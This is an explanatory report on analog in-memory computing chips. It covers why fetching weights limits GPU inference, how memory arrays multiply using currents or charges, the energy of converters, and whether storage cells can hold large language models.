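# Analog In-Memory Computing Chips and the Demand for GPUs

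## Why moving data limits AI chips, and what computing in memory changes

An analog in-memory computing chip stores a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, in a grid of memory cells and multiplies by them there, using voltages, currents or charges. Almost all large AI models today run on digital chips, which store the weights in one place and do the arithmetic in another. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), the programmable chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators.

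A few companies say that analog chips could do much of this work with a hundredth of the energy. They base this claim on a real weakness of digital chips, which, for much of a language model's computation, use far more energy to move a weight to the multiplier than to multiply by it.

### Inference as multiplication by fixed numbers

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Most of the arithmetic is matrix-vector multiplication. Each layer of the network has a grid of weights and receives a list of input numbers. The chip computes each of the layer's outputs by multiplying a row of the grid by the inputs, item by item, and adding up the products.

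Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the inputs are 4 and 5. The first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. Engineers call multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum a multiply-accumulate. They usually count it as two operations, so this layer takes four multiply-accumulates, or eight operations. After some minor processing, the pair (13, 15) becomes the input to the next layer, which has its own weights. The weights stay the same when the inputs change, so if the next inputs are 1 and 2, the first layer multiplies them by the same 2, 1, 0 and 3.

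Language models follow this pattern on a much larger scale. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), a Harvard proposal for a new inference chip, describes this kind of multiplication as the core operation in generating tokens. A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token needs about 70 billion multiply-accumulates per token. Attention, the step that relates the current token to earlier ones, is different because both sides of the multiplication come from the text, so neither is a fixed weight.

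### What it costs to fetch a weight

A large model's weights do not fit on a GPU's processor die, so they are stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies in the same package. To run a layer, the GPU reads that layer's weights from HBM into small memories on the processor, passes them to the arithmetic units, and then overwrites them with the next layer's weights. It reads all the weights again for the next token. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

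The usual figures for the energy chips use to compute and read data come from a 2014 talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz about chips on the 45-nanometre process. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) restates them in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule: 0.4 to 3.7 pJ for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 pJ for a read from on-chip cache, depending on the cache's size, and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for a read from off-chip memory. For a 7-nanometre Google chip, the paper gives 1.31 pJ for a 32-bit operation and 250 to 450 pJ for a read from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The computer architect John Hennessy still uses the old numbers in his 2026 Stanford slides, which list 1.1 pJ for a 16-bit multiplication and 6 pJ for a read from the register file, the small memory next to the arithmetic units.

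Patel and Singh conclude from such figures that fetching data takes about a thousand times as much energy as computing with it. That estimate is too high for a modern AI chip, because the off-chip figures are for 64-bit reads, which can each carry eight 8-bit weights, and because HBM uses much less energy per read than the ordinary memory Horowitz described.

In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a read-heavy test program on three Nvidia H200 GPUs. The memory drew an average of 248 watts, out of the GPU's 700-watt power budget, while delivering 4.52 trillion bytes per second. That is about 55 pJ to fetch one byte, the size of an 8-bit weight, or 6.9 pJ per bit. Adiletta and colleagues use 3.44 pJ per bit for the same generation of memory. The H200 figure includes all the power that the GPU reports for memory,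 even when idle, which may explain part of the difference. The next generation, HBM4, probably won't change the energy per bit much, since Olgun and colleagues model it at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ with one likely choice of voltages.

On an H100, the H200's predecessor, Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation when the arithmetic units were busy. A multiply-accumulate is two operations, so it takes about 2 pJ, including the chip's overheads. Fetching the 16-bit weight takes 55 to 110 pJ, depending on the memory figure used. If the GPU uses the weight only once, the fetch therefore takes very roughly 25 to 55 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Higher figures for GPUs are common. For example, *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the system-level energy at 10 to 100 pJ per operation. That range fits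 a GPU whose arithmetic units are short of data, but it is too high for one whose units are busy.

### Why generating text waits on memory

A GPU uses each weight it fetches many more times in prefill, when the model processes the prompt, than in decode, when it generates the answer. The prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel and use each fetched weight for hundreds or thousands of tokens. In decode, the model produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user, the GPU must fetch all the active weights for every token, and it uses each weight in only one multiply-accumulate per fetch.

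Patel and Singh make this exact with the roofline model, a standard rule for the highest speed that a chip can reach on a given task:

speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A task that performs fewer operations per byte is limited by memory, and one that performs more is limited by arithmetic. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which is close to 300 operations per byte. When a language model generates text for one user, a step called decode, it performs two operations on each two-byte weight, or one per byte, so the arithmetic units do useful work about one three-hundredth of the time.

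For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on one H200, reading the weights once takes about 15 milliseconds at the bandwidth that Olgun and colleagues measured. The GPU therefore cannot produce more than about 65 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. For each token, the memory uses 3.8 joules, while the 140 billion operations use 0.14 joules at 1 pJ each.

The standard remedy is to process a batch, a set of requests that go through the model together. With 32 users in the batch, each weight that the GPU fetches serves 32 tokens, and the energy of the fetch is split 32 ways. Batching works well and adds little expense. Any comparison between a GPU and another chip therefore depends heavily on the batch size. But Adiletta and colleagues point out that larger batches make each user wait longer, which matters for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before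 they answer.

Batching also does nothing for the KV cache. As a model works through a text, it stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, called keys and values, and attention consults them when the model produces the next token. These belong to one user's text, so users cannot share them as they share weights. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that with long texts the bottleneck therefore moves from reading weights to reading KV caches. The size of the cache in bytes, for one user and 16-bit numbers, is

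2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for the two bytes in each number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, which comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token. In the calculations of Patel and Singh, that makes 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for 128,000, against 140 gigabytes for the weights. Thirty-two users with texts of the longer kind would need nearly ten times as much memory for their caches as for the model.

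When Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model on four H100s with a batch of 32, the GPUs drew 90% of their rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. They also used only 32% of their peak memory bandwidth in decode, so slow memory was not the only bottleneck. Some of the time went to starting many small pieces of work, and some to communication between the four GPUs. A chip with no weights to fetch could still lose time to communication if the model had to be spread over many chips.

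Chip makers usually advertise speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and efficiency in TOPS/W, the same figure per watt. One TOPS/W equals 1 pJ per operation, so the H100 above, at its busiest, manages about 1 TOPS/W on 16-bit numbers. Both figures normally describe a chip whose arithmetic units are fully occupied. They are a poor guide to decode for a single user, because at small batch sizes the H100 needs 10 to 1,000 times as much energy per operation, according to measurements by Adiletta and colleagues.

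### Leaving the weights where they are

If the weights never change during inference, a chip could in principle do the multiplication inside the memory that holds them. Only the inputs and outputs would have to move, which for a 1,000 by 1,000 grid means 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The analog version uses physics to do the multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* (2024) describes an analog computer as a physical system set up to obey the same equations as the problem it is meant to solve. IBM Research, which has built several such chips, stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device, which is how easily the device passes current. A voltage across the device produces a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up, which completes the multiply-accumulate.

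People use "in-memory computing" for several quite different designs, and their advantages and problems do not carry over from one to another.

Analog in-memory computing, the kind just described, represents numbers by voltages, currents or charges. The memory cell takes part in the multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to move the weight to a separate multiplier. But the results are approximate, and the chip has to convert digital numbers into analog signals and back. It also needs weights that stay fixed. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), these chips are well suited to inference with fixed weights, but attention and other steps that don't fit this pattern can reduce the benefit.

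Digital in-memory computing does digital arithmetic inside or beside the memory that holds the weights. The arithmetic is still exact, but the data travels a shorter distance. Some designs put the logic into SRAM, the fast memory found on processor chips. Others put small processors next to the memory banks on a die of DRAM, the denser memory used in HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have all built DRAM versions. UPMEM's results are a reason to be cautious about energy claims in this field. The company calculated that its design cut the energy of a 64-bit operation from 3,010 pJ to 170 pJ. Later tests on the hardware, cited by Lee and Bruck, found that some database operations used 11 to 20% less energy and others used 58% more.

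Near-memory computing keeps the processor and the memory on separate dies but places them very close together, for instance by stacking one on the other, so the weights still move but over a shorter distance. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, estimate that putting logic in the bottom die of an HBM stack would reduce power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. For language models in data centres, they prefer this approach to processors inside the memory die, mainly for software reasons, even though those processors offer more bandwidth per watt. With processors inside the memory die, programmers must cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, whereas near-memory designs allow pieces about a thousand times larger. They are less sure about phones, which run smaller models for one user at a time.

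Mythic is an American company that designs analog in-memory chips. Its *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* page offers products for cars, robots, defence and business use. In *How it works*, Mythic claims that computing inside memory makes AI 100 times more efficient, and that 1,024 or more of its 0.7-watt chiplets working together would outperform GPU clusters on language models at a fraction of the energy and cost.

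Buyers choose GPUs for more than multiplying by fixed weights. Even if analog in-memory chips did make that operation a hundred times more efficient, it would still be unclear whether they could take over enough of the work to reduce the need for GPUs, and by how much.

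## How a memory array multiplies

An analog array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Inputs enter along the horizontal wires, the rows, and results leave along the vertical wires, the columns. Each cell connects its row to its column and stores a weight as a conductance, measured in siemens. A cell with a conductance of 10 microsiemens passes 10 microamperes for every volt across it.

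### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a layer has to multiply the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights 1 and 3, which should give 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) at the end of each row turns the digital input into a voltage, here 0.2 volts for the 2 and 0.1 volts for the 1. The cells in the first column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, which stand for the weights 1 and 3. Ohm's law gives the current through each cell:

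0.2 V × 10 µS = 2 µA

0.1 V × 30 µS = 3 µA

Both currents flow into the same column wire. By Kirchhoff's current law, whatever flows into a wire must flow out of it, so 5 microamperes leave at the bottom.

A second column, with cells of 20 and 5 microsiemens, gets the same two voltages at the same moment. Its cells pass 4 and 0.5 microamperes, which add up to a result of 4.5. An array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would do a million multiplications at once.

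*A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025), which simulates such arrays, notes that DACs use a lot of energy to produce 8-bit voltages. Many chips therefore fix the voltage and vary how long it lasts. In the example, both rows could get 0.2 volts, the first for 100 nanoseconds and the second for 50. The first column would then collect 2 µA × 100 ns + 6 µA × 50 ns = 500 femtocoulombs of charge, the same amount that a steady 5 microamperes delivers in 100 nanoseconds. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulate an IBM array of 512 rows and 512 columns that works this way. An 8-bit signed input has 7 bits of magnitude, so its pulse lasts up to 127 nanoseconds.

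### Reading the column

The rest of the chip is digital, so an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has to turn each column's current back into a number. For example, *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip that IBM and the memory maker Micron made by bonding a logic die to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives. The flash holds the weights, with each cell set to one of 16 conductances. The logic die holds the row drivers and the ADCs, and small copper contacts connect it to the flash. The chip has four flash arrays, each with 1,024 row wires and 512 column wires, and every column wire has its own ADC.

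Each ADC counts how many times its column's current fills a small capacitor. When the capacitor is full, a switch sends the current to a second one while the first empties, and a digital counter goes up by one. The final count is proportional to the total charge. In simulations by Luquin and colleagues, this type of converter makes about 6 billion counts per second at 100 microamperes. With the same charge per count, the two columns in the example would give 30 and 27 counts in 100 nanoseconds. Digital logic then rescales the counts to correct for small differences between converters.

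Many layers are too big for one array. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and an array takes 512, the chip splits the layer across eight arrays and adds their partial sums digitally. Burr and Tsai (2025), at IBM, propose a special adder at the edge of the array for this. Splitting a layer reduces accuracy to some extent. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, point out that digital chips usually keep partial sums in wide registers, whereas an analog chip rounds each one before adding it. Each output summed from eight arrays therefore contains eight rounding errors.

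### Negative weights and sliced inputs

A conductance can't be negative, but many weights are. The usual solution is to give each weight two cells and subtract one current from the other. To store −2, the chip sets the "plus" cell close to zero and the "minus" cell to 20 microsiemens. Alternatively, the chip can add a constant to every weight to make them all positive, then subtract the constant's contribution from the result. This offset method can use fewer cells, but Karfakis and Gupta note that an error in the subtracted amount can affect all the columns at once. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (Tatidis, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs of cells as the more robust option.

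Inputs can be negative too. The IBM and Micron chip handles both signs by giving each weight two row wires and two column wires, which cross at four cells. A positive input drives one row and a negative input drives the other. The weight's sign determines which two cells hold its conductance, so that the current always arrives on the correct column. The other two cells stay as close to zero conductance as the flash allows. The chip then subtracts one column's count from the other's. Because each weight takes four cells, an array of 1,024 by 512 wires holds only 512 by 256 weights. For networks that never produce negative inputs between layers, the chip can use one row per weight and hold twice as many weights.

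Chips typically handle inputs with many bits by sending one bit at a time, according to *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022). The inputs 2 and 1 from the earlier example are 10 and 01 in binary. In the first pass, the chip sends the left-hand bits, so only the first row is on, and the column returns 1. In the second pass, it sends the right-hand bits, so only the second row is on, and the column returns 3. The left-hand bit counts double, so digital logic computes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. With this method, each row needs only an on-off switch instead of a DAC, but the ADC has to convert once per bit.

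The chip can slice weights in the same way. If a cell can hold only two bits, an 8-bit weight takes four cells, and the chip shifts and adds their results.

A slice can also hold several bits. Luquin and colleagues split the 7-bit pulse into a 15-nanosecond slice for the upper four bits, in which each count is worth eight, and a 7-nanosecond slice for the lower three. This cuts the time from 127 to 22 nanoseconds and saves energy, but the error in the final digital result rises 2.6-fold. The main source of extra error is the charge left in a partly filled capacitor when a slice ends. That charge is never counted, and in the upper slice a lost count is worth eight. Compressing the whole input into 22 nanoseconds without splitting it would give about seven times the original error.

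The IBM and Micron chip can carry the leftover charge into the next slice. In measurements by Narayanan and colleagues, this clearly reduced the error, while rounding the leftover up between slices had almost no effect.

### Charge instead of current

Some designs add up charge on capacitors instead of currents from the cells. A common version stores the weights as ordinary bits in SRAM and puts a tiny capacitor next to each cell. A logic gate multiplies the stored bit by the input bit, which gives 1 only if both are 1. If the result is 1, the capacitor charges to the supply voltage, and otherwise it stays at zero. The capacitors in a column share one wire, which settles at the average of their voltages. With four capacitors, three of them charged to 1 volt, the wire settles at 0.75 volts, and an ADC reads that as 3 out of 4.

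The attraction of capacitors is precision. The current through a transistor or a resistive memory cell varies from device to device and with temperature, but the capacitance between two metal wires depends almost entirely on their shape and spacing. Naveen Verma, the Princeton engineer who runs the start-up EnCharge AI, says in Power Systems Design that capacitors "only depend on geometry." *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) reports that even very small metal capacitors match each other to within about 1%. Random mismatches partly cancel, so the total error in a column of N capacitors is about 1% × √N of one capacitor's contribution. The column would need more than 10,000 rows before the error equaled the contribution of one capacitor.

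The capacitors can be extremely small. *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array* (2025) describes a chip with 48-attofarad capacitors in the wiring above the memory, about a fortieth of the smallest capacitance the manufacturer normally offers. Charge sharing can also combine slices. When a charged capacitor shares its charge with an equal, empty one, its voltage halves, which matches the ratio between one binary digit and the next. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, use this to weight the slices of an input. They report 1.9 times the throughput of pulse-length inputs and 23 times better linearity.

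Charge-based chips need more space to achieve this precision, since an SRAM cell is much larger than a flash or resistive cell. This can undermine the main reason for computing in memory, which is to avoid moving weights. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, EnCharge's technology chief, Gopalakrishnan (2025), claims accuracy identical to 8-bit digital arithmetic, but also says that the design is "not weight stationary". The chip loads weights into the array, uses them and replaces them, much as a GPU does. Its arithmetic is more efficient, but it still has to fetch a large model's weights from elsewhere.

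### The bits that the converter drops

Whether the array adds currents or charges, it is impractical for an ADC to read the sum exactly. The largest 8-bit number is 255, so the largest product of two is 65,025. The sum of 1,024 such products can reach 66,585,600, which takes 26 bits: 8 for the input, 8 for the weight, and 10 for adding 1,024 (2^10) products. An 8-bit ADC has 256 levels, so if they covered the whole range, each would represent about 260,000 different sums.

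Slicing makes exact reading easier, but only up to a point. With 128 rows, 2-bit cells and one-bit inputs, the largest sum is 128 × 3 = 384, which takes nine bits. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes how storing some weights in flipped form saves one bit. According to the same paper, designs with a separate ADC level for every possible sum have been limited to small arrays or few bits per cell, because the ADC soon becomes impractical as the number of levels grows.

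Most sums fall well inside the possible range, so spreading the ADC's levels evenly over all of it wastes many of them. In Murmann's example, a column adds 256 random ones and zeros. The average sum is 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so nearly every sum lies between about 104 and 152. An ADC that covers only this range has much finer steps for the same number of bits, but it clips any sum outside the range. Karfakis and Gupta stress that the range of sums differs between columns, and many chips use one ADC range for a whole array because separate ranges take too much circuitry. If that range is wide enough for the column with the largest sums, its steps are too coarse for the others.

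The ADC is only one source of error. Narayanan and colleagues ran the IBM and Micron chip in a fast mode and measured its total error, including the effects of imperfect weights and wire resistance, at 4.1% of the largest output. An exact digital circuit with 8-bit inputs and 3-bit weights would have about the same error, even though the chip's cells have 16 levels, or 4 bits. How much error a neural network can tolerate depends on the model and its training.

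### What a conversion costs

Converters use much of an analog chip's energy and space. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of ISAAC, an influential 2016 accelerator design, in which the circuits around the arrays used roughly half the energy and a third of the area. On the IBM and Micron chip, the flash cells in use cover about 0.25 square millimetres, while the ADCs, row drivers and other supporting circuits cover about 5. Some of those circuits are there only for testing, so supporting circuits should take up a smaller share of the area in a product.

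A short calculation shows how the cost depends on the array's size. In one step, an array with R rows and C columns performs R × C multiply-accumulates. For this it needs R × C cell operations, R conversions by DACs and C conversions by ADCs. Dividing the total energy by R × C gives

energy per multiply-accumulate = E_cell + E_DAC / C + E_ADC / R

The more rows there are, the more multiplications share each ADC conversion.

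The terms need numbers. Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024), in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, give formulas for SRAM arrays on a 28-nanometre process at 0.9 volts. They put the cell at about 0.28 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per weight bit and the DAC at about 40 femtojoules per input bit. For an ADC with b bits, following Murmann, they use

E_ADC = (100 fF × b + 0.001 fF × 4^b) × V²

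where fF stands for femtofarads and V is the supply voltage. The first part grows slowly with b. The second part quadruples with every extra bit, because of thermal noise. One more bit requires half the noise, and halving the noise on a capacitor takes four times the capacitance and so four times the energy. The two parts are equal at about ten bits. Going from 7 bits to 8 adds about a fifth to the energy of a conversion, but going from 12 to 13 multiplies it by 3.8.

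The number of bits the ADC needs also depends on the array. Sun and colleagues require the ADC's noise to stay below the rounding error already in the inputs. With their constants, this takes b = input bits + ½ log₂(rows). For 8-bit inputs and 1,024 rows, b is 13 bits, half of the 26 needed for an exact sum. The table applies these formulas to a small and a large array, with weights as precise as the inputs and one conversion per column. Energies are in femtojoules per multiply-accumulate.

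| Array | Inputs | ADC bits | Cell | DAC share | ADC share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4-bit | 7 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4-bit | 9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 64 × 64 | 8-bit | 11 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 8-bit | 13 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

At 4 bits, the large array uses about a sixth of the energy of the small one. At 8 bits, it still uses three quarters as much energy as the small one, and the ADC accounts for 95% of the large array's energy use.

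These totals leave out the digital adders and the memory for inputs and outputs, and a design that slices its inputs or weights spends energy on several conversions. They are still far below the roughly 2,000 femtojoules that a busy H100 uses per 16-bit multiply-accumulate. But specialised digital circuits also use far less energy than a GPU. Murmann estimates that they use 150 to 200 femtojoules at 8 bits, including their local memory, and concludes that analog circuits will struggle to compete above 6 or 7 bits.

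The cell can also use far more energy than it does in the table. In a resistive array, current flows for as long as the pulse lasts, and the energy is voltage squared × conductance × time. In Murmann's example, half a volt across a 10-kilohm cell for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 femtojoules, more than any total in the table. The 10-microsiemens cell from the start of this section would use 40 femtojoules at 0.2 volts for 100 nanoseconds. Designers therefore want cells with very low conductance, but in the phase-change cells that Luquin and colleagues measured, lower conductance came with more noise relative to the signal.

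### Why larger arrays stop helping

The table's 8-bit entries show the first limit on array size. When sixteen times as many array rows share each conversion, the ADC needs two more bits. In the noise-limited range, those two bits take sixteen times as much energy, so the conversion energy per row doesn't fall. Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference*, using a survey of published ADCs. In their model, a conversion uses at least 0.3 picojoules up to 10.5 bits, and this minimum quadruples with each additional bit. Above 10.5 bits, no choice of rows and bits saves energy without losing accuracy.

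Rekhi and colleagues suggest two ways to soften the trade-off. One is to split an 8-bit multiplication into four 4-bit ones, which saves energy if each simpler conversion uses less than a quarter of the energy of the original. The other is to carry each conversion's rounding error into the next, similar to how the IBM and Micron chip keeps charge between slices.

Wire resistance sets a harder limit. It makes the voltage shift along the column wire, which the example assumed was all at one voltage, so distant cells get less voltage than they should. A typical resistance between neighbouring cells is 0.35 ohms. If every cell passes 2 microamperes, the shift at the far end of a 64-row column is about 1.5 millivolts, which is small compared with a read voltage of 0.2 volts. With 1,024 rows the shift would be 0.37 volts, more than the read voltage, so the cells could not all pass 2 microamperes.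 The shift grows with the square of the number of rows because a longer wire has more resistance and also carries more current.

Real designs avoid the worst of this by using smaller currents and letting positive and negative currents cancel inside the column. Even so, Luquin and colleagues found that wire resistance caused most of the circuit error in their 512-row column. The total circuit error was 2.5% of the normal spread of outputs, and a model that included the voltage shift but left out the smaller circuit faults gave 2.3%. When they simulated noise in the memory cells separately, it added about the same amount of error as the circuit. The voltage shift is hard to correct because it depends on which inputs are on at each instant. Tatidis and colleagues warn that in large arrays the resulting error can be larger than the signal.

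A large array also has to be full to use energy efficiently. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of one accelerator, which summed at most 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values per conversion and used 6-, 7-, 8- and 9-bit ADCs respectively. On a layer with many inputs, the larger versions used less energy for conversion. On a small layer, most of the largest version's rows had nothing to add, but each conversion still used the energy of a 9-bit ADC. Over a whole image-recognition network, the two middle sizes used the least energy.

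## Memory cells and how many weights fit on a chip

The cells of an analog array must both store the weights and multiply by them. Several kinds of memory can do this, but the number of rewrites they survive ranges from thousands to practically unlimited, and the time they keep a weight ranges from milliseconds to ten years. They also differ greatly in size, which matters most for large models.

### How each cell stores a weight

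Mythic stores weights in NOR flash, a memory in which each cell is a transistor connected directly to its column wire. To write a weight, the chip applies a high voltage that pushes electrons onto an insulated layer inside the transistor. The trapped charge remains when the power is off and changes how easily the transistor passes current. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash*, Mythic sets each transistor to one of 256 conductances, enough for an 8-bit weight.

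For its next chips, Mythic has licensed a flash cell from a subsidiary of the chip maker Microchip. Microchip's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026) lists a read current of less than 10 nanoamperes. The cells in the earlier worked example passed several hundred times as much current, so this cell should waste less energy and have fewer problems with wire resistance.

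The 3D NAND flash in IBM and Micron's test chip also uses trapped charge, but its cells are stacked in vertical strings across dozens of layers, or tiers. The chip erases a whole block of cells and then programs them one at a time. This takes such high voltages that Narayanan and colleagues had to disconnect the logic die from the flash while they wrote the weights.

IBM's earlier chips use phase-change memory. Each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when disordered, and electrical pulses change the proportion of the two. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 35 million of these cells. The chip writes a row of 512 weights at once, and each weight uses two or four cells.

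TetraMem, a Californian start-up, uses resistive memory, often called RRAM or memristors. Each cell has a thin layer of metal oxide between two electrodes. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) explains that a strong electric field creates a conductive filament through the oxide, and a reset voltage breaks the filament.

A single pulse doesn't reliably produce the right conductance, so the chip has to write and check repeatedly. *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory* (2025) describes a typical procedure for cells with a range of 0 to 150 microsiemens. The system reads the cell at 0.2 volts and stops if the conductance is within 5 microsiemens of the target. Otherwise it applies a pulse to raise or lower the conductance and reads the cell again, gradually increasing the pulse voltage until the cell is close enough. A tolerance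 of 5 microsiemens either way allows about 15 distinct levels.

Much finer control is possible. *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors integrated on CMOS* (2023) reports 2,048 levels in one cell, on a platform that TetraMem developed. But that required precise driving circuits outside the chip, and the 6-bit circuits on the chip could set only 64 levels. The higher levels also use a lot of energy, because the range runs from 50 to 4,144 microsiemens. At 0.2 volts, a cell at the top of that range passes 0.83 milliamperes and uses about 17 pJ in a 100-nanosecond pulse, roughly eight times as much as a busy H100 uses for a whole multiply-accumulate. These limits probably help explain why TetraMem's newest chip, the MLX300, uses 4-bit weights. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* reports that the company sent the design to be manufactured in October 2026 and that the chip has room for 64 million weights.

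EnCharge's capacitor-based design stores weights in SRAM, which holds one bit per cell, so an 8-bit weight takes eight cells. The usual SRAM cell has six transistors, according to *Phase change memory technology* (2010), and a processor can write to it in under ten nanoseconds and practically any number of times. But SRAM loses its contents without power, and each bit takes up more than 120 F², where F is the smallest feature that the manufacturing process can print. *Storage Class Memory* (2019) gives 4 to 6 F² for a flash cell.

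Gain cells are still at the research stage. Each one stores a voltage on a small capacitor, and a separate transistor turns the voltage into a current, so reading the cell does not destroy its contents, unlike in DRAM. In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) simulated an eight-level cell that takes 5 nanoseconds to clear and 10 to write. In ordinary silicon, the charge leaks with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Transistors made of metal oxides leak much less, so cells that use them can hold a value for seconds.

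The table compares the six. The write times for NAND and phase-change memory come from *Storage Class Memory* and apply to ordinary digital use. Setting one of many analog levels takes longer because of the repeated checks.

| Cell and main user | Levels per cell | Time to write | Write cycles | Retention | Weights per mm² | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR flash (Mythic) | 256 | Slow | 100,000 | 10 years | 410,000 | 40 nm, next 28 nm |
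| 3D NAND flash (IBM and Micron) | 16 | 500 µs, plus 2 ms to erase | 10,000 to 100,000 | Non-volatile | 4.8 million | NAND wafer with 14 nm logic |
| Phase-change memory (IBM) | Continuous range | 500 ns | 100 million to 1 billion | Over 10 years | 28,000 to 66,000 | 14 nm |
| Resistive memory (TetraMem) | 16 to 64, or 2,048 with outside circuits | Similar to phase-change | 1,000 to over 10 billion | 10 years | 3,900 (65 nm test chip) | 22 nm, next 12 nm |
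| SRAM with capacitors (EnCharge) | 2 | Under 10 ns | Practically unlimited | While powered | 137,000 (8-bit, digital SRAM chip) | Reportedly 16 nm |
| Gain cells (research) | 8 to 16 | 15 ns | High | 5 ms to seconds | 260,000 (estimate) | 28 nm (simulated) |

The endurance of resistive memory varies widely because it depends on how the chip writes data. *A Multimode Hybrid Memristor-CMOS Prototyping Platform Supporting Digital and Analog Projects* (2023) reports anything from a thousand to a billion cycles on one platform under different programming conditions. *Four-Bits-Per-Memory One-Transistor-and-Eight-Resistive-Random-Access-Memory (1T8R) Array* (2021) describes an array with 16 levels per cell that lasted 100,000 cycles and kept its contents for ten years at 110°C. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* gives a figure of over 10 billion cycles for resistive memory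 in general.

A cell's published retention time may also overstate how long it can hold an analog weight. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) gives retention times of more than ten years for almost all types of resistive and phase-change cell, but a digital cell keeps its value as long as it stays on the right side of a threshold, while any change in conductance makes an analog weight wrong. *Toward Partitioned Reference Readout for Four-Level IGZO Memory* (2026) points out that a published retention time for an oxide gain cell depends on the criterion used in that test and doesn't guarantee that even four levels will stay distinct in another array.

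### Why the whole model has to fit

Analog in-memory computing saves the energy of fetching weights only if the weights are already in the memory cells. A chip that stores its weights in flash can't overwrite them for every layer, the way a GPU overwrites its on-chip memory.

Mythic's current chip, the M1076, holds 80 million weights. To run a model with 70 billion weights by loading one part at a time, it would have to rewrite every cell 875 times for each token. If the cells lasted for the 100,000 cycles that Microchip quotes for Mythic's next generation, they would wear out after about 114 tokens. The chip would also be slow, because erasing alone would take 1.75 seconds per token even if it could erase all its cells together in 2 milliseconds.

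Phase-change and resistive cells last longer, but Ambrogio and colleagues still conclude that every weight must be in place before inference begins, because writing is slow and uses a lot of power, and endurance is limited. Wear is not a problem for a chip that keeps its model. With 100,000 cycles, the owner could load a new model every day for more than 270 years.

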